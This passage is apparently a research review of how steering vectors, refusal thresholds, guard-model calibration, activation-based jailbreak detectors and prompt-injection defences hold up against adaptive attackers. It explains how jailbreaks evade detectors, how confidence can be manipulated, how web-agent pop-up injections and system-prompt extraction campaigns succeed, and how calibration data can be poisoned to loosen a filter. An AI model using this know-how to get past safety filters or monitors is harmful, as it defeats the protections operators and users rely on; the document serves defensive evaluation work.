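If a steering vector does harm because part of it points against refusal, removing that part should make it safe. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, none chosen for a connection with refusal. The test prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, presented both plain and inside two fixed templates. One template forbids the language of refusal, and the other dictates how the reply begins. Both come from earlier work, so this test is also static.

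Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. Without a template, the changes were usually below 15 points. Whether the rate rose or fell often had little to do with the meaning of the steered trait. For example, steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak.

The angle between a trait vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. Li and colleagues compared the cosine of that angle with the change in attack success per unit of steering. Under the template that dictates the opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so attacks succeeded more often when the vector pointed against refusal and less often when it pointed along it. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship under that template but a strong one in the other two conditions. Each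 correlation is based on only about nine vectors.

The vector's direction relative to refusal also affected harmless prompts. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed against refusal lowered the false-refusal rate, and one that pointed along it raised the rate sharply. Moving the refusal threshold would have the same kind of effect, so an operator can't count lower over-refusal as a gain without checking the effect on jailbreaks.

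Li and colleagues then subtracted from each trait vector its component along the refusal direction. The average size of the change in attack success fell in every model, by 11% to 25%. For Qwen2.5 14B under the template that dictates the opening, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Removing the overlap reduced the effect but left most of it, so the overlap causes only part of the effect. That is surprising given correlations above 0.9. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, so a vector orthogonal to one may still disturb the others, and that later layers can recreate the part they removed. A vector's angle to the one direction they measured could then predict its effect well because that angle tracks its angles to the other directions. The measure may also hide some of the improvement. It averages the absolute size of changes on 100 prompts, so random flips either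 way add up instead of cancelling out. It also counts a vector that makes the model safer as a disturbance, so a 20% fall in the average does not mean 20% fewer successful attacks.

### OPIUM

In response to these findings, *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, July 2026) proposed searching for a different vector instead of trimming the old one. Many vectors can produce much the same behaviour, so one of them might have the wanted effect without the unwanted one.

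Let $v_A$ be the original vector and $z_v(x)$ the model's activations on prompt $x$, measured at the last token in some layer after the one where the engineer adds $v$. OPIUM minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lVert z_v(x_u) - z_{v_A}(x_u)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_v(x_h) - z_0(x_h)\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the new vector act like the old one on prompts $x_u$, where the developer wants the steering to work. The second makes the model behave as if it were unsteered on harmful prompts $x_h$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. After each step the method restores the vector to its original length, so that it can't satisfy the second term by shrinking the vector. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search takes minutes with 32 prompts of each kind.

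Aravindan and colleagues tested OPIUM on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and survival instinct. Unsteered Qwen gave harmful answers to 28.7% of 320 plain HarmBench requests. The original corrigibility vector raised this to 45.0%, and the best OPIUM vector lowered it to 26.6%. Deleting the refusal component, as Li and colleagues had done, did not fully restore safety on Qwen and weakened the intended trait on Llama.

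The result depends on the layer at which OPIUM compares activations. For Qwen, two of the four layers tried gave harmful-answer rates of 32.2% and 34.1%, both higher than the unsteered model's. For Llama, every layer tried lowered the rate below the unsteered model's 25.6%. Aravindan and colleagues have no principle for choosing the layer, so an operator would have to test several on labelled harmful prompts.

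They also used the method in reverse to repair a vector that makes a model refuse too much. With the new vector, the model should match the originally steered model on harmful prompts and the unsteered model on harmless ones. The harmless test set was 318 prompts from FalseReject, a collection of benign requests that models tend to refuse.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
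|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| With refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| With OPIUM vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| With refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| With OPIUM vector | 41.0% | 20.3% |

On Llama, OPIUM recovered 43% of the lost answers and gave up half of the added safety. Halving the strength of the original refusal vector might have done about as well, but the paper does not include that comparison. The Qwen result is more interesting because the OPIUM vector beat the unsteered model on both measures, which no change of threshold could do. However, each improvement amounts to 16 prompts, and the unsteered model's harmful-answer rate was 28.7% in one experiment and 32.5% in the other, so a repeat on more prompts would be useful.

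Every harmful prompt in OPIUM's tests was a plain HarmBench request, not a static or adaptive jailbreak, and the prompts used to fit the vector also came from HarmBench. The method is therefore a promising way to counter the rise in harmful replies that Xiong and colleagues found on plain requests. It has not been shown to work under jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé's vectors failed after mostly passing tests on plain requests. Aravindan and colleagues also have not applied it to a vector built to reduce over-refusal.

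Steering may weaken refusal of jailbroken requests, because the loss function preserves the model's unsteered behaviour only on the harmful prompts in the fitting set, and jailbroken requests produce different activations. A developer could add known jailbreaks to that set, though Goyal and Daumé caution that tuning on them may not carry over to new ones. Even if the steered model matched its unsteered behaviour perfectly, it would still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, since unsteered Llama 3.1 8B had a safety score of only 0.55 under the 25 that Goyal and Daumé tested.

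## Tests against attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who can study a defence and keep trying can do far better than a fixed set of jailbreaks like the 25 used against the steered models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published language-model defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Few tests with adaptive attackers cover the corrections used for refusals, so much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, jailbreak detectors and defences against prompt injection.

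### What makes a test adaptive

The strength of an adaptive test depends first on what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, in which the attacker sees the model's weights and internal activations, only its output probabilities, or only its final replies. An attacker may also know how the defence works without having access to the weights. Security researchers usually assume the attacker has this knowledge, because designs leak and a defence that relies on secrecy may fail suddenly.

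Feedback also matters, so an operator who returns harmfulness scores through an API makes the search easier than one who returns only a reply.

A third limit of these tests is that their results depend on the number of attempts and the attackers' skill. On one subset of scenarios, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people entered the competition, so that result reflects many attempts as well as human skill.

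Finally, the attack has to defeat the whole system. A prompt that evades a detector is harmless if the model then refuses it or can no longer interpret it, as happened with many of the rewritten injections in Biswas's test. Testers need to record both outcomes for each prompt, because multiplying the overall jailbreak and evasion rates can misstate how many prompts achieve both. If 80% of prompts jailbreak the model and 50% evade the detector, the product is 40%, but the share that do both could be from 30% to 50%.

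Many careful studies don't test against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Beyond AUROC*, for example, covers only attackers who submit published jailbreaks without optimising them against the detector. When a study does run an adaptive test, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was weak.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

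$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a defence lets each attempt through with probability $p = 0.05$, an attacker who makes $n = 50$ independent attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the defence could let through no more than about 0.1% of attempts.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the true figure can be much lower. Suppose a filter always gives the same answer to the same request and lets 5% of requests through. An attacker who resubmits one request 50 times still has only a 5% chance of success. If half of all requests can never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is about 50%. An operator can also suspend accounts after several refusals, although this only helps if opening a new account is difficult.

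Attack success rates can also rise as attackers learn. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences using a language model that tried to extract secrets from another model's system prompt and revised its attacks after every round of ten. One defence, which repeated its security rules at the start and end of the prompt, leaked something in one of the first 250 attacks, but in 3.8% of attacks over 277 rounds. If the rate had been a constant 3.8%, the chance of at most one leak in 250 attacks would have been below one in a thousand, so the attacker almost certainly improved.

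Deep and colleagues also report that severe leaks came suddenly, after long periods of near-zero scores. This pattern is weaker evidence of learning because they plot the worst leak so far, and a small constant chance of a severe leak would also produce a long wait followed by a jump.

Even recent models resist a smaller share of attacks when the attacker has a larger query budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the maximum budget. Resistance also fell when the attacking model was stronger, so a robustness figure can go out of date even if the defence doesn't change.

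### Nine image defences, tested again

Image researchers had met the same problem earlier. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust either the image or the classifier for each input. Seven use input purification, which alters the image before the classifier sees it, and two use model adaptation, which changes the classifier's parameters or activations while it processes the image. Energy Landscape Steering is designed much like model adaptation, since it moves a language model's activations during generation.

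All nine defences repeat a calculation several times for each image. Seven also rely on an extra network, three involve randomness, and one uses other images for comparison. These features make a defence hard to test. The usual attacks follow a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most increase the classifier's error. Repeated or random steps can hide the gradient without removing the classifier's weakness.

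Croce and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence except its random draws. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or 2 steps against the defence that adds offsets to activations. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10.

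| What the defence does | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Same classifier without the defence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer designed to settle into stable states | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Adds corrective offsets to activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the image to weaken the first prediction | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the image to strengthen the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
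| Alters the image until different versions of it get similar predictions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Alters the image until a network trained with the classifier rates it as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Does the same with a network added to a finished classifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural image structure by comparison with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
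| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Every claim was 5 to 52 percentage points too high. The defences look even worse when compared with the undefended classifiers. Five defences started from a classifier already trained to resist attacks. Four of these made the classifier less robust, and the fifth made no difference. The remaining four defences improved on classifiers with little or no robustness, but none reached 34%.

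The defence that strengthens the first prediction is the closest parallel to rescaling a refusal score. It raises the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen, so it cannot change a decision except through rare rounding errors. Its apparent gain of almost 13 points arose because near-uniform high confidence leaves many attacks without useful feedback. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Temperature scaling could likewise make a guard model look more robust than it is if a tester's attack relied on small score differences that the scaling had flattened.

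The defence that adds offsets to activations originally looked stronger because its developers attacked only the underlying classifier, then tested the defended one on the resulting images. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the gradients were too hard to calculate. The original paper reported about 50% robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% in the table when they repeated its test. An attack using an approximate gradient reduced robust accuracy to 5.6%.

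Some of the original tests contained a simpler mistake. A standard attack program returns the unchanged image when it fails to fool the underlying classifier, so researchers who passed its output to the defended classifier were testing it mostly on clean images.

Croce and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Try attacks developed on the undefended model, including those that failed there, and pass on the altered inputs.
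- Check with attacks that see only scores or only labels that the defended model beats the undefended one.
- Attack the complete defence with full access wherever possible.
- Approximate the gradient where an exact one is unavailable or useless.
- Average over any randomness, or fix it.
- Build an attack for the specific defence, and check that it does better than generic attacks.

The last check is easy to apply to other people's results. An adaptive attacker can always use a generic attack, so if an adaptive attack does worse than a generic one, the search for it was poor, and the result is not evidence of a strong defence.

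The numbers don't carry over to language models, because image attackers can follow gradients very efficiently but may change each pixel only slightly, while chatbot attackers can rewrite the whole request but have less reliable search methods. The comparison with an undefended model still applies. To test a correction meant to reduce over-refusal, evaluators would run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the model with and without the correction.

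### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested four such attacks on image classifiers. One lowers confidence, one raises it, and one makes it random. The fourth, the maximum miscalibration attack, lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.

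For a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ labels, the most this fourth attack can achieve follows from a short calculation. Confidence in a correct prediction cannot fall below $1/K$ without changing the label, and confidence in a wrong one can rise to 1. The largest possible ECE is therefore

$$q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

A guard model with two labels and 90% accuracy could reach an ECE of 0.55 while giving the same labels as before.

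The attacks came close enough to their limits to seriously damage calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of images showing 100 kinds of object, the fourth attack raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing its accuracy of 88%. It needed a median of about 42 queries per image and no access to the classifier's internals. Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For images that started at about 90% confidence, a ten-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average and a ten-point increase took 36.5.

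Obadinma and colleagues then tested recalibration methods and defences against the fourth attack. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (another collection of everyday objects) and German traffic signs, before and after the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.019 → 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 → 0.643 | 0.014 → 0.347 | 0.019 → 0.396 |
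| Spline-based calibration | 0.020 → 0.681 | 0.019 → 0.104 | 0.018 → 0.129 |
| Training on attacked images | 0.035 → 0.431 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.160 |
| Post-processing against query-based attacks | 0.038 → 0.225 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.023 → 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.051 → 0.218 | 0.026 → 0.065 | 0.019 → 0.097 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and was nearly useless after the attack. Training on attacked images helped more but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%.

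Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed themselves, had the lowest or second-lowest ECE in every comparison. It moves low confidence values into a higher, narrower range because it assumes that a good classifier is usually right and that attacks do harm mostly by lowering confidence. The low ECE is less reassuring than it looks, because the fourth attack tends to give wrong predictions higher confidence than correct ones, and compressing the range does not correct that order.

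These attacks matter only if a system acts on its guard model's score rather than just its label. If the system refuses prompts that score 0.8 or higher, an attacker who lowers a harmful prompt's score from 0.95 to 0.6 gets an answer, even though the label is still "unsafe". RISA, which uses two thresholds, would be exposed in the same way. So would a service that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, since an attacker could raise the confidence of a wrong "safe" label to avoid review, or flood the reviewers with harmless prompts that look uncertain. However, all these experiments altered pixels, and nobody has shown that rewording a prompt can change a guard model's confidence as easily.

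### Detectors that read a model's activations

Two studies from 2026 attacked jailbreak detectors that compare a score computed from a language model's activations with a threshold. These studies come closest to directly testing a calibrated refusal score.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's activations align with a refusal direction. They set its threshold on 200 harmless prompts to give a false-positive rate of 5%. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and searched for prompts that would jailbreak the model and evade the detector. On Llama 2 7B, 81% of the attacks jailbroke the model and the detector caught about 4%. On Vicuna 7B, 90% jailbroke the model and the detector caught almost none. Because the detector missed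 nearly every attack, the share of attacks that succeeded at both is close to the jailbreak rate on each model.

The same paper introduced MTK, the detector whose thresholds transferred badly from curated to real prompts in *Beyond AUROC*. MTK tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, which should be harder to imitate than a position along one direction. It still caught 85% of attacks on Vicuna when the attacker knew about the detector. This is a good result, but the people who built the detector also designed the attack, and they used a threshold set on curated prompts. An operator who raised that threshold to flag fewer ordinary prompts would probably catch fewer adaptive attacks too.

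*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) examined JBShield, a detector that flags a prompt only if its toxicity and jailbreaking scores both exceed their thresholds. JBShield's developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings. The adaptive attack succeeded 46% of the time on average across five configurations on Llama 3 8B, and 53% of the time in the most successful one. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds keeps false positives down, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by lowering only one of them.

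Derya and Sunar also recalibrated JBShield with sets of 10 to 50 prompts of each kind, and the attack kept working. This is the most direct evidence that a larger calibration sample does not fix a score that an attacker can control. They did better with a new score, from a replacement detector that compares refusal signals across several layers and positions in the prompt and flags unusual combinations. An attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded at most 7% of the time, but the detector required 13 times as much computation. As with MTK, the detector's designers produced this figure themselves, and an independent attacker might do better.

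### Prompt-injection and web-agent defences

Defences against prompt injection have been tested against adaptive attacks more than refusal corrections have. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On Qwen3 4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest on the fixed benchmark let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

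Tests on web agents, which click and type on websites for a user, show more clearly which kinds of defence withstand attack. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, placed malicious pop-ups on copies of ten websites. The attacker knew how each defence worked and received its feedback, but could not access its weights and had only ten attempts per page. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. The study covers agents that see only screenshots and browser agents that also receive a list of clickable elements.

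| Defence | Browser agent, fixed → adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.3% (fixed only) | 92.0% (fixed only) |
| Four or five content detectors | 87.0–89.3% → 92.0–95.9% | 91.5–92.0% → 95.9–96.9% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
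| Three sets of warning instructions | 89.4–93.7% → 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% → 98.7–99.3% |
| Worked examples of careful reasoning | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent, but adaptation accounts for little of that, since the fixed pages already averaged about 81% and 78%. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had worked against the fixed pages. SnapGuard had mainly reacted to how visually plain the pages were, an incidental feature that the attacker could change.

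No kind of defence worked well. DeAction, which checks actions, did best on the browser agent. Checking actions may be more robust than checking content, because an attacker can disguise a request more easily than its effect. But DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with that agent, which means much of its protection came from stopping work whether or not it was legitimate. On the screenshot agent, it raised only 5 false alarms in 60 runs, but adaptive attacks succeeded 88% of the time.

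Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. Successful attacks fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the screenshot agent and 76.7% on the browser agent. On another set of harmless pop-ups, false alarms rose from zero to 45.6% and 42.1%, respectively. The zero attack success rate was measured on the fixed pages, so it does not show how well the retrained detector would work once attackers adapted to it. A detector that uses only the screenshot may have no good way to stop these attacks, because the malicious destination was not visible there.

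All these agents and attackers used small models, and the main agent had 8 billion parameters. A stronger agent might ignore more of the pop-ups, but a stronger attacker might write better ones.

Some newer defences enforce fixed rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing them with an attacker who knows the rules, and measuring how much useful work the agent can still do. In June 2026 it described their resistance to strong, optimised attacks as unknown.

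### Two defences that held

PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions before an agent reads the text. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this defence with an automated method that generates attack templates and refines them based on which ones succeed. With GPT-4.1 as both agent and filter, the five best templates found against the defended agent succeeded in 0.34% of cases. The filter wrongly flagged 0.70% of clean inputs. Many adaptive tests do not provide an end-to-end result like this one, with a low false-positive rate.

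The adaptive attack on PromptArmor seems to have been fairly weak, which limits what the test proves. Templates refined against the undefended agent succeeded against it 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues removed the defence, templates refined against PromptArmor succeeded only 37% of the time, so the search had produced worse attacks. PromptArmor also missed a smaller share of the adapted injections, 2.3% compared with 4.9% of the others. Under the last of Croce's recommendations, an adaptive attack that the detector catches more often than a generic one is a reason to doubt the search. Evading the filter may also conflict with controlling the agent, which would partly explain the results and count in PromptArmor's favour. The test included neither human attackers nor attackers with access to a model's internals.

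The second success is the output filter tested by Deep and colleagues, which used ordinary code to block any reply containing text from the system prompt. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks across six campaigns, although six campaigns of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. Instructions, delimiters and input screening all failed within 39 to 277 rounds. When several of these weaker defences were combined without the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none revealed a secret.

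The filter has the advantage that the wording of a prompt cannot change how it compares two strings. But the count of zero leaks is largely a result of how the experiment measured them. The scoring program also searched for exact text, so a secret that the model encoded, spelled out or paraphrased would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells testing for such systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

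The number of attacks also makes the result look more precise than it is. If the 15,000 attacks were independent, zero leaks would put the true rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence. But attacks within a campaign build on each other, so it is better to count the six campaigns. With zero successes in six campaigns, the success rate per campaign could be as high as 39% at the same confidence level.

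The output filter is relevant to refusals only where an operator can list the forbidden text in advance. That is possible for a password, which is a fixed string, but harmful advice can take any number of forms, so recognising it still requires a classifier. PromptArmor is closer to refusal, since it relies on a model's judgement. Its task is still easier in one way, because an injected instruction usually conflicts with the user's request, while a jailbreak comes from the user.

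### Refusal thresholds, tokens and steering

No published work appears to test adaptive attacks on a refusal token, RISA, a temperature-scaled guard model or a steering vector fitted to reduce over-refusal. Rahman and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on conformal thresholds, but without a strong search method. Apart from developers' red-teaming of their own deployed classifiers, the closest evidence comes from the tests of HiddenDetect and JBShield, so conclusions about the other corrections are drawn by analogy.

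The analogy is stronger for some corrections than for others. Rescaling scores or changing the threshold cannot stop an attacker who gives harmful prompts the same scores as harmless ones. The only uncertainty is how hard such prompts are to find, and for HiddenDetect's refusal-direction score, an attacker with full access found them for most requests. A refusal token might be harder to attack, because the model uses every layer to compute its probability, or easier, because the training that taught the model the token may not have included jailbreaks. The re-tested image defences give reason to distrust steering gains measured with generic attacks, but those defences protected classifiers against tiny changes to pixels, which is a different problem.

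A direct test would be easy to design for an open model. The tester would set the corrected and uncorrected systems to the same false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, then search for attacks on each separately with the same budget. An attack would count as successful only if the reply helped with the harmful request, because some prompts evade the score but no longer work. The tester would report success rates after one, 50 and several thousand attempts to show whether the correction prevents attacks or only makes them take more attempts.

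## Evidence from deployed systems and repeated recalibration

A fixed calibration correction becomes outdated, but an operator can refit it every week. Refitting keeps it accurate only if attacks change slowly enough and most of the new labels are correct. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on ten months of dated prompts, from February to December 2023.

### A detector left alone for nine months

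The collection has 19,650 harmless prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts come from WildChat and have their real dates. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from dated posts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites, which Piet and colleagues relabelled by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 using templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. They recovered the votes for 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and put a different harmful request into each.

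Piet and colleagues describe the collection as real user interactions, but this overstates what it contains, because most of the jailbreaks use votes as a proxy for use. Each of the 76 templates appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that learns one template gets credit for it repeatedly. The drift in this collection is mostly change in the templates' popularity.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on the first month of data to detect jailbreaks, then froze it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. There were roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so 5.5% is about 20 missed prompts, and one or two new templates could account for them.

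A new threshold would have caught only some of these misses. In the last month, raising the false-positive rate tenfold, to 1%, would have cut the miss rate from 5.5% to 2.5%. Retraining cut it to 0.3% with no extra false positives, so most of the loss in detection came from how the detector ranked prompts.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Human labels for every prompt would cost too much, so Piet and colleagues let the detector label its own training data. Let $D_k$ be the training set in week $k$, $X_k$ the prompts that arrive that week, and $\hat y_k(x)$ the current detector's verdict on prompt $x$. The next detector trains on

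$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{(x,\hat y_k(x)) : x \in X_k\}.$$

A detector can learn from its own labels only if attacks change in small steps, a condition that Piet and colleagues state. Suppose someone rewords a known jailbreak template and the new version scores 0.8. The detector labels it a jailbreak, and retraining raises the scores of similar prompts, so a further rewording that would have scored 0.4 now scores 0.7. But if an entirely new template scores 0.1, the detector labels it harmless, and the next detector learns to let it through.

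The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed. The false-positive rate is 1% except in the first row, where it is 0.1%.

| Set-up | No retraining | Retrained on human labels | Retrained on own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining, 0.1% false positives | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
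| One week of starting data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| One week of starting data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining on the most uncertain half of the prompts | 2.0% | – | 2.2% |
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining of a smaller model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| One month of starting data, weekly retraining of a new output layer on a frozen model | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

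The main result, that self-labelling did as well as human labelling, held only for the larger model, with a month of starting data and every prompt included. Under those conditions the retraining schedule hardly mattered, and in the last month monthly retraining did as well as weekly. With only a week of starting data, at a 1% false positive rate, self-labelling was worse than leaving the detector unchanged. It helped at a stricter 0.3%, where weekly retraining cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7%, but monthly retraining cut them only to 4.4%.

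The last row is the most relevant to lightweight corrections, because a new output layer on a frozen model is close to an activation probe. When trained on human labels, this layer had the lowest miss rate in the table, so the model's internal features could separate the prompts. Its miss rate was higher with the model's own labels because those labels were misleading.

These smaller differences call for caution because Piet and colleagues ran each set-up outside the main comparison only once. They ran the main comparison ten times, and the frozen detector's result had an uncertainty of two percentage points.

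### How refitting can go wrong

Labels often arrive late because a reviewer or an outside report has to find the attack first. Piet and colleagues did not test late labels separately, but they did test longer retraining intervals, which also delay updates to the detector. With human labels every two months, the detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks. A delay of weeks therefore did little harm on this data, where old templates stayed in use for a long time. It would do more harm if attackers abandoned a template as soon as it stopped working.

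Successful attacks that nobody notices are a worse problem. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that search for jailbreak text, neither of which appears in the main collection. It caught 9% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 12% of 1,200 GCG prompts. Under self-labelling, the roughly 1,450 missed AutoDAN prompts would enter the next training set as harmless examples. The researchers did not retrain the detector on them, so nobody knows how much damage that would do.

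The researchers also built a second detector to find jailbreaks that the self-trained detector misses. It starts from prompts whose replies a moderation tool flags as harmful. A language model removes the harmful request from each prompt, and the system tries ten other harmful requests in its place. If these produce five or more kinds of harmful reply, the prompt is marked as a jailbreak. Among prompts that had produced a harmful reply, this method caught 51% of AutoDAN attacks and 79% of GCG attacks, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-trained detector. An operator could add the detected jailbreaks to the training data, though the study did not do this. Because the method depends on the moderation tool, an attacker who gets the answer in code may escape both detectors.

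Attackers can also plant prompts in the data used for refitting. Piet and colleagues assume attackers who do not adapt to the detector, so their results don't measure this risk. For example, suppose an operator resets only the threshold, using 10,000 recent prompts presumed harmless, and sets it to flag 1% of them, or 100. If an attacker gets 100 blatant requests into that collection, all scoring 0.98 or more, those requests account for all 100 flags. The threshold rises to about 0.98, and a subtler attack scoring 0.9 gets through.

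Smaller amounts also matter. If planted prompts make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the collection and outscore everything else, a target of $\alpha$ gives a false-positive rate on the genuine prompts of

$$\frac{\alpha - \varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad (\varepsilon \le \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the result is about 0.5%. The operator believes the filter meets its target, but it is half as strict as intended. In Shire and Kim's contamination test, a probe reset this way caught almost no harmful prompts.

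Calibration data can contain jailbreaks even if nobody has deliberately poisoned it. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among their WildChat prompts, or about 0.27%, and removed them. That share exceeds the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues use to set thresholds on WildChat. Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow set of weapons topics, so most of those jailbreaks would probably score low. But if a general-purpose filter were tuned to refuse 0.1% of uncleaned WildChat prompts, all the prompts it refused could be real attacks.

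Hand-checked harmless prompts avoid this contamination but go out of date, as thresholds set on curated instructions did when they were applied to ordinary chat. A sensible compromise is to refit on recent traffic and reject any new threshold that misses more attacks than the old one on a separate, hand-checked set. This check would expose a poisoned refit, but not an attack missing from the set.

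### Inputs that the fitting data lacked

Some shifts arrive all at once with a new product feature. Google's Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training probes on such prompts is expensive, so Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on short prompts and tested them on long ones. A probe that averages tokens using learned weights missed 10% of short cyberattack requests but 87.9% of those inside long prompts. A probe that uses a plain average missed 99.1% of the requests inside long prompts. A 100-token request inside 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 0.01% of the prompt, so it barely affects an average.

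The researchers fixed this by having the probe take a weighted average of its token scores within every window of ten tokens and keep the highest result, so surrounding code cannot dilute a short request. This design missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts, without training on any. Taking a maximum can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for one. The selected design flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, while one that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82%.

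It is less clear whether a new threshold would have fixed the original weighted-average probe. That probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, so its threshold was probably too high for long inputs. Kramár and colleagues do not report how many attacks a lower threshold would have caught. Training on long prompts cut the probe's miss rate to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

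Their threshold reflects an explicit trade-off. If $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on validation dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$, they choose

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

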